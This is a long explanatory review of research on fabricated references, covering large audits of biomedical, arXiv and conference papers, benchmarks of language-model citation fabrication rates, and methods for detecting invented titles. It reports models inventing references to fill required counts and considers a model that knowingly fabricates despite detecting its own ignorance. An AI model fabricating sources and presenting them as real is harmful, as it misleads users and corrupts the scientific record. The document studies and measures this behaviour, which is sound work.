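False alarms become a bigger problem as an audit grows. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. At that scale, a program that wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000 would produce about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the 4,046 references they ultimately listed as fabricated. They estimated that about 9% of that list was wrong. If so, the whole process misjudged only about one real reference in 270,000.

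Tools that anyone can download perform far worse than this. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest good references, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty ones. An editor can use these tools to decide which references to check, but rejecting papers based on the flags alone would mean rejecting many whose references are sound.

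İlter's paper corrects a false alarm in its first version, which reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. Prompted by a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit using the surveys' original source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. The second audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.25).

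Most of the 939 citations that the first program had labelled "phantoms" referred to real works. In many cases the PDF had lost the space after a DOI, so the program looked up the DOI with the next word stuck to the end and got no result. Another 208 matched nothing in the reference lists and were probably pieces of tables and captions. None of the 939 was among the 13 fabrications, nine of which were in papers from which the first program had extracted no citations.

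The 13 were also hard to recognise. İlter calls nine of them "chimeric" because they combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Two had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so looking up the identifier would have seemed to confirm them. An automatic comparison of authors caught only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

Missed fabrications are harder to count than false alarms because usually nobody reviews the references that a program accepts. Xu and colleagues checked a random 400 accepted references and found no further problems. This is reassuring, but the miss rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean more than 16,000 missed fabrications in 2.2 million citations.

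### Two large audits

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, started counting fabricated references after nearly publishing one. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz describes using a chatbot to polish a commentary and checking all the citations. A journal editor still found a fabricated one that the chatbot had added.

Topaz and colleagues examined 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, they kept the 77% that had a PubMed ID. Their program compared each reference with the PubMed record for its ID. From the mismatches, filters removed parsing errors, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed references that had only shortened or garbled a real title.

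The program then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as an error if the program found the work under a different number, and as fabricated if it found nothing. The 9% estimate comes from three reviewers who independently checked 500 entries without seeing the program's results. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.71), and their check did not measure how many fabrications the program had missed.

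The 4,046 fabricated references were in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 between New Year and mid-February 2026. Most affected papers had only one or two, but CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that in a 2025 article on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references that the program could check were fabricated. The fabricated ones fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because doctors' guidelines draw on reviews.

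Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the overall rate of fabrication without deciding whether each reference was fabricated. Some references always fail to match a database because the work is obscure or the program has misread the title. The researchers reasoned that this background rate should stay about the same from year to year, so any rise above its level before 2023 would measure fabrication.

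They applied this to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. A search by title matched 95.1% of the references. Removing non-academic sources and re-reading badly parsed titles cut the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a final search in Google Scholar reduced it further.

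The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

### Why the estimates for PubMed Central differ

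Both audits cover PubMed Central, so their results there ought to be comparable. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each. If 0.27% of those are fabricated, there are about 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, about 27 times the 51.3 per 10,000 that Topaz and colleagues found in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in just over three years.

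| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period compared | October to December 2025 | August 2025 |
| References checked | Those with a PubMed ID | All academic references |
| Method | Confirming each case | Excess over the pre-2023 rate |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | 51.3 | About 1,400 |
| Share of checked references | About 0.013% | 0.27% |

Dividing by the number of references each group checked narrows the gap only to about 21-fold. The bigger issue is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed ID. A paper that does not exist has no ID of its own, so they could detect a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's ID. Any fabricated reference without an ID fell into the 23% of references they left out. They describe that group as mostly websites, books and reports, but if only about 1.2% of it were fabricated, that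 would account for Zhao and colleagues' whole estimate.

The two groups also handled doubtful cases differently. Topaz and colleagues excluded anything that looked like a garbled real title, which reduces false accusations but probably also discards some chimeric references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate includes everything that made references harder to match after 2022. If authors began citing more obscure sources, or if the databases covered the newest papers less well, the estimate would rise without any fabrication. Zhao and colleagues report that further tests gave consistent results, and they think their figure is more likely too low than too high.

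A third count suggests that the figure from Topaz and colleagues is well below the true one. *Nature* and the company Grounded AI analysed more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. According to The Slop's *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don't exist*, they confirmed problems of this kind in 65 publications, or around 1.6%. That is about seven times the rate Topaz and colleagues found for the same year, and it is based on confirmed cases rather than a statistical excess. The comparison is rough because the five publishers also cover fields other than medicine.

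However, İlter's 0.14% for arXiv surveys is lower than Zhao and colleagues' 0.39% for arXiv as a whole, although 50 surveys on one subject are a small sample. The true rate in PubMed Central is probably between the two audits' estimates. Topaz and colleagues' count is best read as a minimum, but it is still good evidence of the trend because they used the same method throughout.

### What ties the rise to language models

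Every large count of invalid citations rises after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which suggests that language models contributed. Xu and colleagues found that the share of the conference papers they studied with at least one invalid citation stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then reached 1.61% in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent meeting.

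However, the steepest rise came only about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days between a biomedical paper's submission and publication. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues saw the same delay on preprint servers, where papers appear almost at once. They suggest that the change came when chatbots gained search tools and research assistants that collect citations automatically. If so, the rise depended on both how people used the models and what the models could do.

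Zhao and colleagues also used the wording of abstracts to estimate how much authors had used language models. Subfields of arXiv with more signs of AI writing had more fabricated references, though the correlation of 0.441 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The same was true of individual papers with more signs of AI writing. People who cited nonexistent works tended to have published less before 2023, and small teams did it more than large ones. These patterns fit the idea that authors paste in a model's suggestions without checking them, but they would also appear if hurried authors polished their prose with a chatbot and took their references carelessly from somewhere else.

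None of this shows where a particular reference came from. Topaz and colleagues list other possible causes, including paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. The same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total and covered subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. A paper mill may use a language model, so the two explanations can both be true. The "Heimdallr" reference was in print before ChatGPT existed, and the background rate in Xu and colleagues' conference papers would account for more than half of the 2025 figure.

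Some fabricated references do contain clues to their origin. A NeurIPS 2025 paper cited "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering", and İlter found the same two invented co-authors on different entries in one survey. İlter thinks independent human slips are unlikely to explain such clusters, but does not treat the clusters as proof that a model was responsible.

The firmest evidence comes from authors who have explained what they did. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the authors gave Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, asked it to turn them into formatted references, and submitted the result unchecked. They presumably had real papers in mind, and Copilot replaced them with works that do not exist. This also shows how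 a fabricated reference could end up with a genuine PubMed ID, as in the cases Topaz and colleagues could detect.

Even when a model certainly wrote the reference, the published paper is poor evidence about the model's honesty, because it contains only what the author kept. The author may have deleted the model's warning that the reference was uncertain, or the model may have misread a web page it found in a search. Researchers who ask models for references directly have found much higher fabrication rates than the audits have, partly because no author has removed the bad ones.

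### Getting into print and being cited again

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and found that by August 2025 their rate of fabricated references was 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Submissions had grown so much, though, that an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references still got through.

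Peer review removed few of the remaining fabricated references. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The true share may be somewhat lower, because an unmatched reference is sometimes a real work missing from the databases, which an author has no reason to remove. Still, reviewers do not seem to be looking for fabricated references. Of 30 reviewers who answered Xu and colleagues' survey, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fabricated one in a submission.

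Corrections after publication are also rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. Other researchers go on citing these papers and so spread any conclusions that rest on a fabricated source. There is less evidence that researchers cite the fabricated works themselves.

Google Scholar creates an entry for a work it has no copy of if other papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of unmatched references since 2024 already had such entries, which means that the same nonexistent title was in more than one reference list. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses one that had collected 43 citations. These entries can also mislead a checker. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing the same title, so their count would miss a fabricated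 reference that spread widely enough.

The most repeated reference in Xu and colleagues' study, which gives the wrong title for AugMix, had 220 citations on Google Scholar. It is a bibliographic error rather than a fabrication. It may not have spread from paper to paper, because Xu and colleagues found that the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, supplied the wrong title. They did trace one clear case in which later papers copied a faulty citation from an earlier one.

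A repeated fabricated reference is weaker evidence of copying than the repeated misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied, because two people who ask the same model similar questions may both get the same fabricated reference. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, fabricated references recurred less often than real ones, but some did recur. A better test would track a fabricated reference whose combination of title, authors and identifier is so odd that separate requests are unlikely to reproduce it. İlter proposes using chimeric references as markers in this way, and considers it an open question whether later papers copy them.

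Fabricated works can also have real DOIs. Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, issues them for what people upload. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a study that found 1,655 Zenodo records with invented authors, nonexistent journals and false publication dates. A program that only checks whether a DOI works would accept a reference to any of them.

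## Measuring how often a model fabricates references

To measure how often a model fabricates references, researchers ask it for some and check whether each one exists. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder asked two versions of ChatGPT to write short student papers on 42 subjects, each citing at least five scholarly sources. Their paper, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414.

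Later papers still quote these percentages, although both models are long out of date. The figures also depend on what Walters and Wilder asked for and how they counted fabrications. Every later fabrication rate depends on similar choices, and a different test can change a model's rate severalfold.

### Two large benchmarks

Besides auditing conference papers, Xu and colleagues tested 13 models. They gave each model one representative paper from each of 40 fields of computer science and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references. They requested 375,440 references in total, but about 9% of the replies were not in the required format, and their program could extract only 331,809. The program found no matching title for 50.3% of those extracted. The researchers checked 400 of the unmatched references by hand and found that 392 were invalid.

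The rates ranged from 14.23% to 94.93%. They combine requests made with and without web search, so the table also gives the closed-book rate.

| Model | Released | Closed-book | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.7% | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 42.3% | 41.9% |
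| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 42.5% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | June 2025 | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | April 2025 | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 95.3% | 94.9% |

Naser tested ten models, mostly smaller ones, on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Across 69,557 references, fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini fabricated less often than OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 fabricated more often than Anthropic's older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%).

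Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models with stronger ones, so the rates describe the models of 2025. The effects of the test's design are likely to hold for longer than the rates.

### What Naser's rates measure

The rates are probably too high, although Naser calls them conservative. They include near matches, which Naser labels "probable", and most of these turned out to be real papers. If probable matches count as real, the rates fall to between 9.3% for GPT-5-mini and 23.8% for Kimi K2.5. Llama 4 Maverick moves from fourth place to second, and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last. Haiku 4.5 still does worse than Haiku 3.5, but by a smaller margin (22.8% to 19.2%).

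Another set of figures doesn't seem to fit the first. Naser asked for either the most important papers on a topic or the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. The hallucination rate was 55.0% for important papers and 74.1% for recent advances. If all the references had come from these two requests, the overall rate would be between 55.0% and 74.1%, but it is 42%, and nine of the ten models have rates below 55.0%.

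The most likely explanation is that the overall figures include a third task, in which Naser gave the models a list of papers and told them to pick the five most relevant. Judging by the number of responses, the models did this as often as they answered the other two requests combined. At five picks each time, about 30,000 of the 69,557 references would come from this task. Copying a title from a list takes no recall, so these references would lower every model's fabrication rate.

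The effect could be largest for GPT-5-mini, which gave only 3,555 references in total. If it always picked five papers from the list, 3,030 of its references were picks and only 525 came from memory, and those 525 could include most of its 406 failures. For GPT-5-nano, the same calculation gives fewer references from memory than it had failures, so the models can't all have followed the instructions exactly. Still, GPT-5-mini's overall rate of 11.4% is probably well below its closed-book rate. The rates for the two kinds of request are a better guide to recall, although they also count probable matches as hallucinated.

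Naser also concludes that fabrication is "prompt-induced", because the models gave no references in 3,030 responses where nobody had asked for any. But the instructions for those responses told the models not to cite papers or authors, so the result shows only that the models followed instructions. To learn whether they fabricate references unasked, a researcher would have to ask them an ordinary question without mentioning references.

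A weaker version of Naser's claim is plausible. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents. When the prompt set no requirements for citations, unsupported claims were more common than fabricated references. Not asking for references may therefore change what a model makes up without making the answer more reliable.

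### Whether the model may give fewer references

A model that can name only six real papers on a subject can respond to a request for ten by listing those six or by inventing four more. Xu and colleagues' prompt allowed only the second response, because it required exactly the number requested and ruled out an empty list, an explanation or an apology. They also asked for "realistic and credible references", a phrase that could describe invented papers as well as real ones. The resulting fabrication rates are for models that couldn't abstain, and may be much higher than the same models' rates would be if they could.

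Naser told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that was confident about only three could not do both. The two GPT-5 models gave less than half as many references as most of the others, and Naser suggests that their developer may have trained them to cite only when confident. A low fabrication rate can therefore come from knowing more papers or from leaving more out, and a test that reports only the rate can't distinguish the two.

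GPT-3.5 showed a less deliberate form of abstention in Walters and Wilder's test, giving fewer than the five references requested in 12 of its 42 papers. In one paper it noted that the entries were samples "not meant to represent actual sources". Given that warning, the model did not claim the references were real, but any fabricated ones still count towards the 55%.

Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references, and took this as a sign that the models' knowledge was the limiting factor. That may not follow, because a model that listed real papers first and then started inventing them should fabricate a larger share of a longer list. The lack of a difference suggests that models mix real and fabricated references from the start, or that even ten references exceeded their knowledge.

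Other tests give conflicting results on this point. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models 144 research questions and asked first for a paragraph with five references, then for a survey of several approaches with eight. The share of references with a confirmed match rose from 38% to 48% for a version of Claude Sonnet, but fell from 9% to 2% for Qwen 2.5 14B, a much weaker model. The survey request changed both the kind of writing and the number of references, so either could explain these shifts. Perhaps a broad survey lets a model use the well-known papers it knows, but leaves more gaps to fill if it knows only a few.

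Davis and Mahmoud studied 36 documents and found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. This fits the idea that pressure to supply references causes fabrication, but the sample is small, and "inconsistent" references may include real papers with wrong details.

### Recent papers and classic ones

Asking for recent work raises the fabrication rate more reliably than any other change. Zhao, Tang and Qian repeated their requests for five references but limited publication dates to a period ending in 2025, typically five years long. Confirmed matches fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models still gave almost all the references a permitted year, but they invented more of the papers. In Naser's test, all ten models did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for recent advances than when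 asked for important papers.

Xu and colleagues report an even stronger trend, with invalid references rising from 27.61% of those dated 2000 to 98.75% of those dated 2025. These dates are less informative because the models generated them. A model that usually gives fabricated papers recent dates will produce this trend however well it can recall recent work. The other two tests avoid this problem because the researchers set the period.

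### Closed-book tests and tests with search

In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning together barely changed the average fabrication rate, which was 52.7% without them and 54.8% with them. GPT-5 got worse, from 42.5% to 59.0%, while ERNIE 4.5 improved, from 75.8% to 68.1%. The researchers accessed the models through a reseller and warn that its settings may not have activated each developer's own search tools. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how well search works, but it shows why a combined rate is hard to interpret.

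Tests of ordinary chatbots raise the same difficulty. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of ChatGPT-5 with questions based on orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.1%, were fabricated. An earlier study of ChatGPT-4o mini found a rate of 7.9%. The two studies used different questions and differed in whether the chatbot could browse the web, so the slightly lower rate is not good evidence of progress, and neither rate should be compared with a closed-book rate.

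### What to count, and what to divide by

Some references can't be clearly classified as real or fabricated. Zhao, Tang and Qian gave these a separate label, "unresolved", which covered between 36% and 61% of references depending on the model and the request. For Claude Sonnet with no limit on dates, 15.7% of references were fabricated and 46.2% were unresolved. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained doubtful. If the same proportions hold for Claude Sonnet's unresolved references, its fabrication rate is about 37%. Counting every unresolved reference as fabricated would give 62%.

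Including bibliographic errors in the count can have an equally large effect. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested chatbots on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. It found that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated. Fabrications made up 39% of GPT's inaccurate references and 68% of Grok's, so counting every inaccuracy would give rates of about 69% for GPT and 74% for Grok. The two chatbots look similar on that measure, although Grok fabricated references nearly twice as often.

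The size of the improvement between models also depends on whether fabrications are counted per reference or per paper. In Walters and Wilder's test, GPT-4's fabrication rate per reference was two thirds lower than GPT-3.5's. But GPT-4 gave nearly twice as many references per paper, so the average number of fabricated references per paper fell only from about 2.9 to 1.8, a smaller improvement for a student who has to check the whole list. The overall rate also depends on the types of publication cited. GPT-4 fabricated 8% of the books it cited but 70% of the book chapters, so a test in a subject that relies on edited volumes would give it a much higher fabrication rate.

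Two smaller studies help show how much these choices matter. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) asked three models to survey work in fields such as machine learning, bioinformatics and law. It had two people label about 200 references, with a separate category for real papers with wrong details. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o for six reviews of research on mental disorders and checked all 176 references by hand.

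| Model | Test | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Misra and Udandarao | About 12% |
| GPT-4o | Linardon and colleagues | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Zhao, Tang and Qian, any year | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Zhao, Tang and Qian, recent years only | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Naser, probable matches count as real | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Misra and Udandarao | About 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Naser, probable matches count as hallucinated | 34% |
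| Llama 4 Maverick | Xu and colleagues, closed-book | 44% |
| GPT-5 | *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | 7% |
| GPT-5 | Xu and colleagues, closed-book | 43% |

Each model's highest fabrication rate is between three and six times its lowest, so a claim that one model fabricates less than another is weak unless both rates come from the same test.

### Whether fabrication follows ignorance

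If models fabricate references because they lack information, they should do it more often when their training text contained less about the relevant work. This would apply to small literatures, which few other documents mention, and to new papers, which other authors have had little time to cite or which appeared after the developer collected the text. The increase in fabrication when models are asked for recent work fits this explanation well.

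Linardon and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o fabricates more references on topics with less published research. In June 2025 they asked it about three disorders that differ in public awareness and in the amount of published research. For each disorder, they requested a general review and a specialised review of digital treatments, each with at least 20 references. The fabrication rate was 6% for major depressive disorder, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

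| Disorder | General review | Digital treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

The totals fit the ignorance account, but the separate reviews fit it less well. There have been more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. If ignorance causes fabrication, body dysmorphic disorder should have had the highest fabrication rate, but it did not. GPT-4o gave only 17 references in that review, so it may have stopped when it ran out of papers instead of inventing more. Chance is an equally good explanation, since each cell in the table comes from a single review and one bad review can change the result.

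Fabrication rates also tend to be higher in fields with smaller or less accessible literatures, with some exceptions. Xu and colleagues' average rates ranged from 28.8% for research on language processing to 80.2% for the much smaller field of digital libraries. In Naser's test, artificial intelligence had the lowest rate and structural engineering the highest. Naser suggests that structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, which appear less often in training text. But Xu and colleagues found a rate of 57.3% for artificial intelligence, which has one of the largest and most accessible literatures of all. Grok 4 Fast raised that average by fabricating every reference in the field. It mostly combined parts of titles from the example papers in the prompt, which looks more like a poor response to the request than a lack of papers to cite.

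Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, used the citation counts of individual papers to estimate how often each had appeared in the training text. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computing topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 were fabricated.

For the real papers, Niimi measured how closely the model's version of each reference resembled the true one. The similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75). Niimi rescaled the similarity *s* to run from 0 for the worst match to 1 for the best, and fitted the curve

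logit(*s*) = −2.360 + 0.523 · ln(citations).

This reaches the halfway point, *s* = 0.5, at about 90 citations (ln(citations) = 4.51). Niimi identifies a second threshold at 1,248 citations, beyond which the model reproduces references almost perfectly. That threshold is less convincing because it is just the lowest citation count in a group of nearly perfect references, and the model gave wrong references for some papers with far more citations. For example, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, journal and last author for a paper with 12,218 citations.

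The model's titles and first authors became more accurate even at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals improved only at around 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi thinks the model usually bases the year on when a subject was popular, which is another reason to distrust trends based on model-supplied dates.

This is good evidence that models remember the details of well-known papers better. It is weaker evidence about fabrication, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citation count, so Niimi had to leave the fabricated references out of the curve. In an earlier step that did include them, Niimi scored each reference 2 if correct, 1 if partly correct and 0 if fabricated, and found averages of 1.25 for highly cited papers and 0.73 for the rest. Those averages are what one would get if all 17 fabricated references were in the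 less-cited group, where having no citations would put them automatically. Without them, that group's average would be about 1.09, and the difference would shrink from 0.52 to about 0.16.

The evidence supports the view that models fabricate more where they know less, and it is strongest for recent papers. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because a model that doesn't know a paper could leave it out. Davis and Mahmoud's result suggests that the wording of the request affects whether it does. The pattern also doesn't rule out misrepresentation. A model that detected its own ignorance and invented references anyway would also do so most often on obscure and recent subjects, so counting fabrications can't distinguish it from a model that was only guessing.

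### People and models compared

Xu and colleagues ran the same program on references from people and from models, all within computing, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The program flagged about 0.12% of references in conference papers published from 2020 to 2025. In the models' closed-book lists, it flagged 53% on average. The best of the 13 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had 15% of its references flagged, more than 120 times the rate in the published papers.

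Checking the references by hand widens the gap. Only 603 of the 2.2 million published references, or 0.03%, were untraceable, while nearly all the flagged model references that the researchers checked were invalid. Some people who wrote the later papers probably used models, so the rate for people working without them should be even lower.

The program may also have missed some fabricated references in the published papers, but even if it missed as many as 0.75%, DeepSeek's rate would be nearly 20 times higher. Zhao and colleagues' audit of papers from many fields gives a higher upper bound. Before their final search in Google Scholar, 1.54% of references had no match, including real works that the databases lacked and references that models had fabricated. Even that is about a tenth of DeepSeek's rate.

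The conditions were far from equal, however. People who can't remember a reference normally look it up or leave it out, and Xu and colleagues' closed-book test allowed neither. Authors also choose which works to cite and can stop when they have enough. Co-authors and editors may remove a bad reference before anyone counts it, which is why Zhao and colleagues treat rates from experiments on models as an upper bound for what reaches print. A fairer comparison would be with a researcher who had to write down 20 references on a set subject from memory, and we can't tell from published papers how many of those would exist.

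## Asking a model about the references it has produced

This kind of test began with a 2023 experiment, published in a conference volume in 2024, in which Agrawal and colleagues asked models about titles that the same models had produced. They wanted to find out whether a model has some sign that it does not know a paper.

"Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?" starts from the idea that a model which cites a paper should have other information about it, such as who wrote it. If the model has learned about a real paper, it should name the same authors every time someone asks. If it has invented the title, it has to invent the authors too, and may name different people each time. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what a suspect was holding. Witnesses who never saw a gun can all answer "yes"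 to "Was it a gun?", but they are unlikely to invent the same detailed description.

### How the experiment worked

Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from the 543 in a standard classification of computer science. They asked six models to list the titles of five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They counted a title as fabricated if a Bing search for its exact words found nothing.

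Agrawal and colleagues then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. One was a direct query, in which they asked whether the reference exists. They used three versions of this query. The first was only the question, the second mentioned that a language model had generated the reference, and the third also showed other references for comparison. They put each version to the model ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.

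An indirect query asks for a detail of the reference, in this case its authors. Agrawal and colleagues asked for the authors three times in separate sessions, so that the model could not copy an earlier answer. They then had the model compare the three answers in pairs and estimate how much the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. If an answer did not contain a list of authors, the overlap was 0. The score is the average of the three overlaps:

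score = (*o*₁₂ + *o*₁₃ + *o*₂₃) / 3,

where *o*₁₂ is the overlap between the first and second answers, and so on.

The paper illustrates the method with the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". One answer listed Mark Braverman and three co-authors, another Ran Gelles and two co-authors, and a third Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff. No name appears in more than one list, so the average overlap is 0. The model answered "yes" when asked directly whether the survey exists.

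Agrawal and colleagues also describe the answers GPT-4 gave for two titles it had invented. The table shows how all three scores are calculated, assuming that the answers naming the statistician John Tukey named nobody else and that the remaining answer for that title did not include him.

| Title | Authors named in three sessions | Overlaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey | Three unrelated groups | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
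| Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization | Tukey twice, someone else once | 100%, 0%, 0% | 33% |
| Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making | Hillier and Lieberman three times | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |

The tester picks a threshold to turn a score into a decision. If titles that score at least 50% count as real, the test rejects the first two titles and accepts the operations research book, which does not exist.

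### How well the answers separated real and fabricated titles

GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. The other four models fabricated between 66.2% and 76.7%.

Agrawal and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the scores separated real titles from fabricated ones. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For GPT-4 the area was 0.887 with the plain direct query and 0.878 with indirect queries. The plain query does not hint that the reference may be false, so the separation did not depend on such a hint.

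Indirect queries worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Averaging the scores from both gave the best results for every model. But no method worked well on the two smaller Llama 2 models, and the smallest did worst even though it fabricated less often than the middle one (68.3% against 76.7%).

The paper also prints the indirect-query scores for random samples of 30 real and 30 fabricated titles from both GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

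| Titles | Score of 0% | In between | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, real | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| GPT-4, fabricated | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, real | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| ChatGPT, fabricated | 23 | 6 | 1 |

With a threshold of 50%, the test would accept 21 of GPT-4's 30 real titles and 3 of its 30 fabricated ones. If the same proportions held for all 1,000 titles, filtering with it would reduce the share of fabricated titles from 47% to about 11%, but would discard 30% of the real ones. A threshold of 30% does better on this sample, accepting 25 of the real titles and the same 3 fabricated ones. The samples are small, so these figures are rough.

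Some of the labels are also doubtful. The search marked GPT-4's "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy" as fabricated, but the paper lists an identical title as the closest match. ChatGPT's "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" counted as real because of what looks like a news headline about quantum entanglement. Such errors can make the test look better or worse than it is. GPT-4's title scored 0%, which is a success for the test if the work is fabricated and a failure if it is real.

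### Where the questions mislead

Indirect queries can fail when an invented title resembles a famous work. GPT-4 said that Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman wrote the invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" because they wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Its answers agreed perfectly, but they only showed that the model associates those names with the subject. Its answers also agreed 100% for an invented title about "the 4EM Approach" to enterprise modelling that closely resembles a real one.

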